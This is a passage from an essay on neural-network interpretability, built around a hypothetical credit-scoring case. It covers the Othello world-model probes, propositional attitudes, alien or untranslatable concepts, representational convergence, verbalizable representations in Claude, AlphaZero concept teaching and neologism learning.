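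To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They counted as errors any differences between the model's most probable moves and the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that can arise in real play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. In 1,000 positions that can't arise, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The model therefore used the altered board state to predict moves, even when that board could not have appeared in its training data.

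All this suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated, non-linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description. They trained linear probes to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest point tested | Best accuracy at any layer |
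|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The first linear probes failed to recover disc colour because the player about to move alternates between black and white. A direction that represents "mine" therefore corresponds to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum of the two can do. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better than colours, because the rules for a legal move depend only on them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern.

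This description made it easier to intervene as well. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations in many small steps, but Nanda and colleagues made one addition at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the size of the change. The model made 0.10 errors on average after they flipped a disc this way and 0.02 after they erased one, compared with about 2.7 without the change.

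The Othello network clearly meets Harding's first two conditions. The low error counts suggest that the interventions left the model's representation of the rest of the board mostly intact, since which moves are legal depends on those squares too. The network also meets the third condition, because the altered activations misrepresented the board and the model's moves followed them. Explaining one of the model's own illegal moves would require the opposite experiment, in which someone finds an error in the model's representation of the board, corrects it and checks whether the model then makes a legal move.

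The model's internal representation of the board does not explain everything the model does, however. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the board right. When few squares are empty, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. Changing the representation of the board still changed the moves in these positions, so the model probably had more than one way of choosing them.

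The main finding seems to hold for other networks too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all reached up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board and learned similar features of it.

Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a model, as happened in the search for black and white. An analyst who probed SmartCredit for income in euros might find little if the network stored income as a share of the monthly repayment. The analyst's task is also harder because the Othello researchers could calculate the true position after every move, whereas nobody has a complete list of the facts that make a borrower risky.

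### What the model believes, and what it wants

Suppose the bank's language model processes a hypothetical in which Lucie loses her job. An auditor who found patterns for "Lucie" and "unemployed" active together might conclude that the model had wrongly represented her as actually unemployed, when it had represented this only as a hypothetical.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should look for propositional attitudes as well as concepts. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "Lucie is unemployed". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it or giving it a probability of 25%. In his own lending example, a system that believes that members of some group are often denied loans is very different from one that has this as its goal, even though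 the concepts, and even the proposition, could be the same in both.

Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a record of all the most relevant attitudes in an AI system over time. For Lucie's application, the log might show that the model was nearly certain that she arrived last year, supposed that she lost her job, and aimed to keep the bank's expected loss below some figure. Chalmers expects activations to encode the attitudes that are active at a given moment and weights to encode standing attitudes, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person holds even while asleep.

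It is controversial whether AI systems have minds, so Chalmers also allows for generalised attitudes that don't require one. Even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. In this thin sense, SmartCredit might have something like a probability that Lucie will default. It is less clear that it has goals. Training adjusted its weights to reduce error, but the finished network need not represent low error as a goal.

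To find an attitude, researchers have to show what a state does as well as what it is about. Williams and colleagues describe how research on belief came to do this. Early studies used probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one called this extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that such probes generalised poorly, and objected that a state isn't a belief unless it drives behaviour that fits its content. Other researchers then built better datasets and intervened on the states to check their effects. The bank could use interventions to tell whether a state is a belief or a supposition. Removing the pattern for "unemployed" should change how the model describes Lucie's present finances if the pattern belongs to a belief about her. If it belongs to a supposition, the main change should be in the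 model's answer about what would happen if she lost her job.

### Whether content can be found inside

As externalists, Cappelen and Dever would say that these researchers are looking for content in the wrong place. Cappelen and Dever also compare the network with people, who have only brain tissue inside their heads but explain themselves to each other all the time without knowing any neuroscience. One might conclude that we don't need to look inside SmartCredit either.

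The comparison shows only that knowledge of the brain is usually unnecessary for understanding people. Lucie has a lifetime's experience of how people make decisions, but nothing comparable for SmartCredit. Even with people, knowledge of the brain sometimes helps. Someone who leaves the food on the left side of his plate after a stroke may say that he isn't hungry, but a brain scan would probably explain his behaviour better.

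Philosophers disagreed about what evidence to use in interpreting a mind long before they discussed neural networks. Chalmers recalls that in 1973 Donald Davidson proposed working out what a person believes, wants and means from behaviour alone. David Lewis replied the next year with a version in which the interpreter may use every physical fact about the person. SmartCredit's engineers have nearly every physical fact about their system, and it would be odd to ignore most of them.

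The soil scientists' network, which happens to have the same weights as SmartCredit, gives externalists a better argument, one that applies to internal states as well as outputs. The engineer's probe found newcomers because somebody had supplied the arrival dates, but the soil scientists could train a probe on matching activations and find salt. So we can't read content directly from the weights. But we can still learn from the weights, and not from the history of training, which patterns affect the output and how they combine.

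The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a middle view that combines the two. According to Shea, many explanations in cognitive science work because a system contains internal items that stand in useful relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact to help perform some task. On this view, the item that does the representing is inside the network, but what it represents depends partly on the function for which training preserved it.

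This could help with the two explanations of Lucie's refusal. Suppose the engineers find a pattern that responds to both recent arrival and a short credit history. The old files may include some citizens who returned after years abroad with no credit history. If they do, and the pattern also helped the network score those people correctly, training kept it because it tracked short histories, and the engineers shouldn't call it a newcomer feature. If the files include no such people, there may be no fact about which of the two the pattern represents.

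The middle view seems the most plausible, and it fits the Othello research. Researchers had to experiment on the network to learn that it used "mine" and "yours" instead of colours, but those activations are about an Othello board only because the training games came from Othello. Cappelen and Dever could accept much of this, since they already appeal to what training selected when they explain how an output attributes high risk to Lucie.

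### When several accounts fit the same network

Several explanations of what a network is doing may still fit the results of experiments on it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds. In one example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to calculate this is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if only the first check is true. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either check is true.

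Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that gave all the right answers by themselves, and tried to interpret the units in each one as logical steps. They found many such circuits, and several valid interpretations of each. Then they started from candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that corresponded to each step, meaning that altering the units changed the output exactly as altering the step would. They tried only two algorithms for this network, and both matched it perfectly, each in more than one place.

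Exclusive-or has only four inputs, so few inputs could show that an account of the network is wrong. A network like SmartCredit receives far more varied inputs, which should rule out more accounts, but it also has far more parts in which someone could find an account that fits. The result is still a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that every model has a unique ideal explanation, though they could answer that the ideal explanation has to pass further tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people could instead accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network, or require several kinds of evidence for it.

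Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about causal abstraction, the theory behind the second kind of search. To show that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. They mostly use linear maps, but the theory doesn't require this. The paper proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions there is a map from any network to any algorithm. Roughly speaking, the map can compute the algorithm's steps itself, like the probe that calculated Lucie's star sign. An auditor could then "show" that SmartCredit adds up debts and missed payments, and also that it begins by estimating how long the applicant has lived in the country.

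Allowing only linear maps would prevent this, but researchers then need a reason to think that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a non-linear representation of this causal kind in a large pretrained language model. It also describes small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are plainly non-linear. The lack of examples in large models is only moderate evidence that those models store information linearly, because researchers mostly look for linear representations.

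Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on what we take it to represent. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance non-linearly but represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity, linearly. Similarly, the Othello model's representation of the board looked non-linear until researchers probed for whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

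An auditor who reports what SmartCredit represents should therefore say which kinds of map were allowed and which rival accounts the tests ruled out. Lucie can ignore rival accounts that differ only on which units perform the computation. But the newcomer and credit-history accounts differ on whether records from her old bank would help her, and the bank can test that by adding those records to her file and running SmartCredit again.

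## Checking whether the model's concepts match ours

The newcomer account and the credit-history account of Lucie's refusal both use ideas she already has, but SmartCredit might sort applicants in a way that fits neither. People sometimes call such a system alien, and they can mean at least four things by it:

- The model reaches a familiar result by an unfamiliar method.
- It has a category much like one of ours but draws the boundary in a different place.
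- It uses a concept that people lack but could learn.
- It uses a concept that people could never grasp.

Neel Nanda, who also worked on the Othello network, published a good example of an unfamiliar method with other colleagues in 2023. They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again at 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using two rules from school trigonometry:

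$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

The same method works on an ordinary clock. Nine o'clock is at 270°, and adding five hours turns the hand another 150°. The rules give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, which are the values for 60°, the position of two o'clock. The network used several such circles at once, which made the right answer stand out.

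The network was still adding, though by a method hardly anyone uses. If SmartCredit calculated Lucie's debt ratio by a similar method, she could dispute the ratio just as before. Larger language models do something similar. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found that these models represent weekdays and months as circles and use the circles in this kind of arithmetic.

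A misplaced boundary can do more harm. Demichelis mentions an image system that drew a human arm whenever someone asked it for a dumbbell, because every dumbbell in its training photos had an arm holding it. We know what dumbbells and arms are, so we can describe the mistake exactly. Similarly, SmartCredit might rate most applicants the way loan officers do but classify citizens who have returned from abroad as high risk.

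People can learn some concepts they lack. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, as Pierucci and colleagues note, and an English speaker can learn the difference from a few samples. If SmartCredit used a category that no bank had named, Lucie could argue about it once somebody had taught it to her, but she could do nothing about it if nobody could ever explain it.

### Why agreement on past cases is not enough

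In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and people examine it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and they don't examine it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But the first claim implies that emeralds nobody examines until after the date will be blue.

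Suppose the bank's officers count people as high risk when they have too much debt. SmartCredit might count people as high risk when they have too much debt and interest rates are below 6%, or when they have very little debt and rates are higher. If rates stayed below 6% throughout the years covered by the bank's files, the officers and SmartCredit would agree on every file.

The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but Goodman argued that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. He added "bleen", which applies to blue things that people examine before the date and to green things that they don't. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" artificial, since they would have to define it as grue before the date and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we are right to make predictions with "green" because people have long done so successfully.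 SmartCredit's categories have no such history. Training finds some category that fits the files, and which one depends on the network's design and the training procedure. A language model may be less likely to pick up categories like grue, because its training text is full of human predictions made with human words.

Auditors have one advantage over Goodman, who couldn't examine an emerald from the future. They can enter an interest rate of 7% today and see what SmartCredit does. If the network doesn't receive interest rates or anything that reveals them, it can't treat people differently because of them. But it's hard to know which combinations of inputs to test, since even thirty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion.

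The auditor also needs to know how often people agree with each other. Suppose the bank collects 200 unusual applications. If any two officers agree on about 85% of them, but SmartCredit agrees with a typical officer on only 60%, the network probably draws the boundary differently from the officers. If the officers agreed with each other on only 62%, there would be no single human concept for SmartCredit to match.

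Demichelis compares interpreting a network to a problem posed by W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its position. Demichelis applies this to an image classifier whose training images showed wolves only in snow, and which learned to treat snow as a sign of a wolf.

A photograph of a wolf on grass would expose the classifier's mistake, but Quine's problem is harder to settle. He pointed out that "gavagai" could also mean "undetached rabbit parts". Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so pointing can't separate the two meanings. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but would first have to translate "same". Quine argued that several translations would fit everything the speaker says.

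Lucie can mostly ignore this deeper problem, because if two interpretations of SmartCredit's category agree about every possible applicant, the same evidence will help her under both. But a category like the classifier's "wolf" could keep her from getting a mortgage, so auditors should look for interpretations that disagree about some applicant and test SmartCredit on that applicant.

### Whether a set of concepts could be wholly alien

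In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a completely untranslatable language. If we could translate nothing, we would have no reason to think that the sounds were a language. To interpret speakers, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true by our standards, because otherwise we couldn't connect their words with anything.

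A similar argument applies to SmartCredit. If its states had no connection with debts, payments or anything else we could identify, engineers would probably think it was broken. They would have no reason to say that it represented borrowers in an alien way.

Thomas Nagel objected that there might still be things we can't understand. He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could not understand some of other adults' science, and a philosopher among them who argued that there could be no concepts beyond their understanding would be wrong. We could be in the same position. Davidson could reply that these people would understand much of what other adults say, so this is only a partial failure of translation.

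Partial failure of translation is the more realistic worry about AI, and Davidson's argument does much less to rule it out. His example is someone who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. (Both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) The speaker may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use "yawl" differently from us. Davidson thought there was no sharp line between having different beliefs and having different concepts, and that we can identify either kind of difference only if we already share a great deal. But a network could share nearly all our concepts and still have a few that we can't translate.

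Unlike Davidson's interpreter, researchers can also correct a pattern inside SmartCredit and see whether the score changes. This can help them tell whether the network represents a fact about an applicant incorrectly or uses a different concept of high risk from ours.

### Counting concepts that nobody can describe

Pierucci and colleagues take the possibility of untranslatable concepts seriously. They call all the distinctions that a model represents and uses its model-native semantic space, *M*. The human-interpretable part, *H*, contains those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. Whatever is left is the xeno-semantic space:

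$$X = M \setminus H$$

Its members are "xeno-representations". As in Harding's tests, a representation has to carry information that the network uses.

Pierucci and colleagues then use a mathematical argument to compare the number of possible distinctions with the number that people can describe:

1. At any point in its calculation, a network is in some state, which is a list of activations.
2. A property is any set of these states, such as all the states in which a certain unit's activation is above 0.7.
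3. Every description, whether in words, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols. We could put all such strings in one endless list, starting with the shortest.
4. If there are infinitely many possible states, no such list can cover every property. Choose an endless sequence of different states, and define a new property that includes the first state only if the first property on the list leaves it out, the second state only if the second property leaves it out, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list.
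5. Some properties of the network's states therefore have no finite description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision and have finitely many states, so Pierucci and colleagues give a second version. A network with *N* possible states has 2^*N* properties. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states and about 10^308 properties. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are only about 10^300 descriptions of up to 150 symbols. Even if each described a different property, they would cover fewer than one property in a hundred million.

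The mathematics is correct, but it concerns every possible property, and almost all of these are arbitrary sets of states that no network uses. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that only experiments can show whether trained models contain xeno-representations.

A stronger objection is that anything a real network uses has a finite description. The network's weights and rules of arithmetic fit in a file, which specifies exactly how the network responds to each state. So no real network could use a property that has no finite description. Some of the properties a real network does use may have no short description, but Lillicrap and Kording's reasons for worrying about that don't depend on this argument.

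The argument applies equally well to people. A loan officer's brain can be in a vast number of states, so almost none of the properties of those states have a description that anyone could write down. Yet nobody would conclude from this that the officer rejects applicants using concepts that people can't grasp. An argument that gives the same result for the officer and for SmartCredit can't show that SmartCredit is more alien than he is.

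Pierucci and colleagues are more convincing when they discuss research methods. Like probes, some other methods start from human labels, such as a trait described in ordinary language or a fixed list of visual concepts. Even with sparse autoencoders, researchers usually judge the resulting patterns by whether they can name them. These methods will mostly find human concepts whether or not models contain others. For example, an engineer who probes SmartCredit for thirty items on the application form will find at most those thirty.

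This weakens the evidence that models think as we do, without being evidence that they think differently. The engineer could learn more by measuring how much of the variation in SmartCredit's scores the thirty items explain. If changing the items' patterns inside SmartCredit accounted for nearly all of that variation, an unknown concept could have only a small effect on most applicants' scores.

Pierucci and colleagues would search for xeno-representations by looking for structures that researchers can locate repeatedly and alter with predictable effects, but can't label consistently. In one of their hypothetical examples, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. They suggest that "expectation violation" would only roughly describe what these have in common. But most readers can begin to see the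 similarity, which suggests that people could learn this concept. Their definition covers such concepts as well as any that people could never learn. Researchers might also fail to label a structure because it combines several familiar concepts, in which case it wouldn't be alien.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Experiments provide good evidence that networks use information people don't notice. Changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a network classify a dog as a cat. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues investigated why in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They very slightly altered thousands of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, so that a trained network classified each one as another kind chosen at random. They then relabelled each photograph to match the network's classification. To a person, the result looked like photographs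 with random labels.

They then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they always changed each kind into the same other kind, so that what people could see consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got about 44% right. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also help to distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs.

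These networks' categories clearly respond to different patterns from ours. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that these patterns might be real features of the world that scientists should study, or artefacts of how the networks process images. Artefacts can be useful too. A lens flare isn't in the sky, but someone looking at a photograph can use it to work out where the sun was. The flare also depends on the lens, so someone who mistook it for an object would go wrong when the photographer changed lenses.

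People may still be able to understand the patterns in the experiment even if they can't see them, just as physicists understand ultraviolet light very well. Engineers can also train networks to rely less on such patterns, though this usually reduces accuracy, so this kind of mismatch depends partly on how they choose to train the network.

A credit scorer given enough data could use patterns that don't resemble anything a loan officer would look for. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Lucie's file is a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, including how many commercial posts she has "liked" on Facebook. A faint pattern across thousands of these numbers might predict default. If the pattern came from the way one website recorded people's activity, it could stop working when the website changed.

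### Whether different models arrive at the same concepts

If separately built models kept arriving at the same categories, that would be some reason to think the categories reflect the world and that people might share them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They found that as vision and language models grow larger, the two kinds increasingly agree about which things are similar. They suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

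Their main measure uses pictures with matching captions. A vision model processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. For each pair, researchers find the ten pictures that the vision model represents as most similar to the picture, and the ten captions that the language model represents as most similar to the caption. If three of those ten captions belong to pictures among the ten, the pair scores 0.3. Researchers then average the scores over all pairs.

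*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size alone can raise some measures of similarity between models. Models with longer lists of activations can look similar by chance when researchers test them on few examples. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

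To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They then calculated

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

where *s* is the original score, 1 is the highest possible score and τ is a level that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. If a pair of models scores 0.30 and τ is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.125.

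Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One standard measure compares the overall arrangement of everything the models represent. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are near each other, but found little evidence of convergence on the distances between them or the overall arrangement.

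Even this agreement is rather rough. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, the ten nearest neighbours a model finds for a picture may not be very similar to it. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of examples to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the average score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that handled the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. For a picture of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in a different pose.

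When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of examples instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The models therefore seem to share broad categories such as "car" but organize the details differently. More detailed captions increased agreement, but the improvement levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. Agreement also tended to rise with the strength of the language model, but this trend levelled off when they measured the strength of recent models by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

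Agreement about similarity doesn't show what the models represent. Landau and Keren point out that these comparisons can't distinguish whether a category two models share is *dog* or *dog, or horse in bad light*. The comparisons were also only between models, so the models could have converged on something we have no concept for. Human captions and photographs probably make this less likely for broad categories.

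There is more evidence that models draw the boundaries of concepts differently from us than that they have concepts we could never grasp. Lucie's mortgage could still depend on where a model draws those boundaries. Two models, one given her bank statements and the other her letters, might both classify her as self-employed but group her with different self-employed people.

### Concepts a model uses but does not put into words

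Human words may cover only a small part of what goes on inside language models, even though the models learn from human writing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models. For each word or piece of a word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which change to the activations would make the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get one general pattern for each word or piece. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that can be made by combining a small number of these patterns. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

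In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They also divided the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the part outside it. Replacing only the part inside put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of equal size to the part outside.

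The percentages measure variation in the activations, not the number of concepts, and much of the variation outside the J-space came from representations of ordinary things such as sports. They therefore do not show that more than 90% of what the model represents is impossible to put into words.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue them. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no number words appeared in the J-space, and replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width of one passage, number words did appear and the model answered 46. The same replacement changed its answer to 65. The model could therefore use the width without having it ready to put into words, even though line width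 is a familiar concept.

According to Anthropic, when researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still spoke normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

The method mainly finds concepts that a single word or part of a word can name, so it could miss "payment holiday" and isn't well suited to finding concepts people have no word for. Pierucci and colleagues' complaint about methods that start from human concepts therefore applies here too.

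The language model that refused Lucie might use the length of her credit history in the way Claude used the width of the lines. Asking the model about the length of her credit history could bring those words into its J-space without showing what it had used to reach its decision. The bank would still have to test whether the model had used the length by changing it in her file.

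## What can be done when no human concept fits

Suppose the bank's engineers find a pattern of activations in SmartCredit that lowers Lucie's score, and no name they try for it fits. Many of the applicants who have the pattern arrived in the country recently or have short credit histories, but some were born there and some have held accounts for decades. There is little evidence that networks use concepts people could never grasp, so the engineers may just not have thought of the right description yet, but the bank has already refused Lucie and she wants to know why.

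When an AI system uses a concept that people don't have, engineers could study examples until they learn the concept themselves, or invent a word for it. They could get another program to describe the pattern in ordinary language. They could also use the concept without understanding it, as most people do with medical terms.

### Learning the concept from examples

The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

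They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, like the direction for "mine" in the Othello network. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of a game before it chooses a move, so they could compare the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a list of weights *v* such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step *t*. Here *z*⁺ is the list of activations in the preferred continuation, *z*⁻ is the list in the rejected one, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose three units have activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 in the preferred continuation, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the rejected one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 meet the condition, because they give 0.9 and 0.3. Many other weights would too, so Schut and colleagues compared each preferred continuation with several rejected ones and favoured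 weights that were mostly zero. If AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates. To find the useful ones, they tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in positions involving that concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest for not being new enough. To measure novelty, they recorded the activations produced by 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and did the same for positions from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its weights more accurately than patterns from human games could. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both steps. Even these were new only compared with games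 people had played, and a grandmaster may know ideas that never came up in those games.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then solved four new puzzles for each concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

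| Player | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The 2025 paper prints the last result as 7 of 15, but its percentages only make sense if the total was 16.) Altogether, the players raised their score from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

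Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how far chance could have moved that average. Their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if we treat each concept as one observation, so the gain is less certain than they suggest. The study also had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues accept that AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. To guard against a similar problem with the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions and compared the results, but they did not do this with the grandmasters.

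One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop first went further up the board, Black chased it away with a pawn, and it retreated to the grandmaster's square. The only difference was that Black's pawn had moved, but this weakened the protection around Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, White would have been in a losing position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards.

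Even Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the concept is. They describe it roughly as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, and warn that their explanations may not fully capture it. The grandmaster may therefore have learned to use a concept that nobody can state. That is enough for playing chess. But a loan officer who learned SmartCredit's concept in the same way could predict its scores and still be unable to tell Lucie what had counted against her.

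Lending decisions are also harder to check than chess moves. AlphaZero wins its games, so its unusual moves are probably good. SmartCredit's pattern might come from an error in the old files, and officers who learned it from examples would learn the error too. The bank should therefore check whether the pattern predicts repayment before teaching anyone to recognise it.

### Inventing a word

Chess players use words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns that would take much longer to describe. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machines' concepts too. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit OpenAI found in 2017 whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The name makes it easy to assume that the unit responds to what people call sentiment. A new word would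 remind researchers that it probably responds to something different.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may always be possible to describe a concept in existing words, if the description is long enough. They argue that a new word is still useful, because if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, conversation would be very slow, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to have a short name for a concept that people often need to discuss, but it doesn't show that existing words couldn't express the concept.

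The researchers also tried to learn a word from a model. They had Gemma, a language model from Google, write several answers to each of many questions and score them all. They then added a word to its vocabulary for a new sense of "good", and adjusted only the numbers representing that word until asking for a "good" answer in this sense made Gemma write more like its own highest-scoring answers. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to the answers it wrote when asked for "extremely good" ones, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, it refused to give one, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The word therefore revealed something about Gemma's standards, though the researchers could also have found this by reading its scores.

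Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, took this further with seven new words for simple properties of an answer, such as being short or flattering. On average, a new word moved Gemma's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual answers to the examples used for training. They then asked Gemma what each word meant and tested its descriptions by using them in place of the word. Long descriptions moved Gemma's behaviour 83% of the way on average, but the best single synonyms moved it only 39%. Some descriptions worked badly. For example, one new word made Gemma use "like" for about 9% of its words, but Gemma's description of that word produced only about 3%.

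A description can also pass this test and still mislead people. After training a word to produce one-sentence answers, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to four. "Lack" apparently works as a request for brevity in these models, which no English speaker would guess. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

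The researchers had chosen all seven properties themselves, so these experiments don't show that the method works for concepts people lack. For SmartCredit, which doesn't process sentences, the bank could give the unexplained pattern a name, such as "SC-risk". Telling Lucie that she was an SC-risk would be more honest than calling her a high credit risk, because she would know she had to ask what it meant. But the name could also make a bad category sound respectable. If the pattern turned out to be mostly a way of recognising newcomers, "SC-risk" would make that harder to notice, and an officer might be comfortable using it.

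### Translating activations into ordinary language

A third approach is to let a program write the description. Pierucci and colleagues mention natural language autoencoders, a recent method that turns a model's activations into text and then tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text has preserved. This gives researchers a measure of how much a description leaves out, which they usually lack when they label a pattern by hand.

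One simple way to score a reconstruction is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

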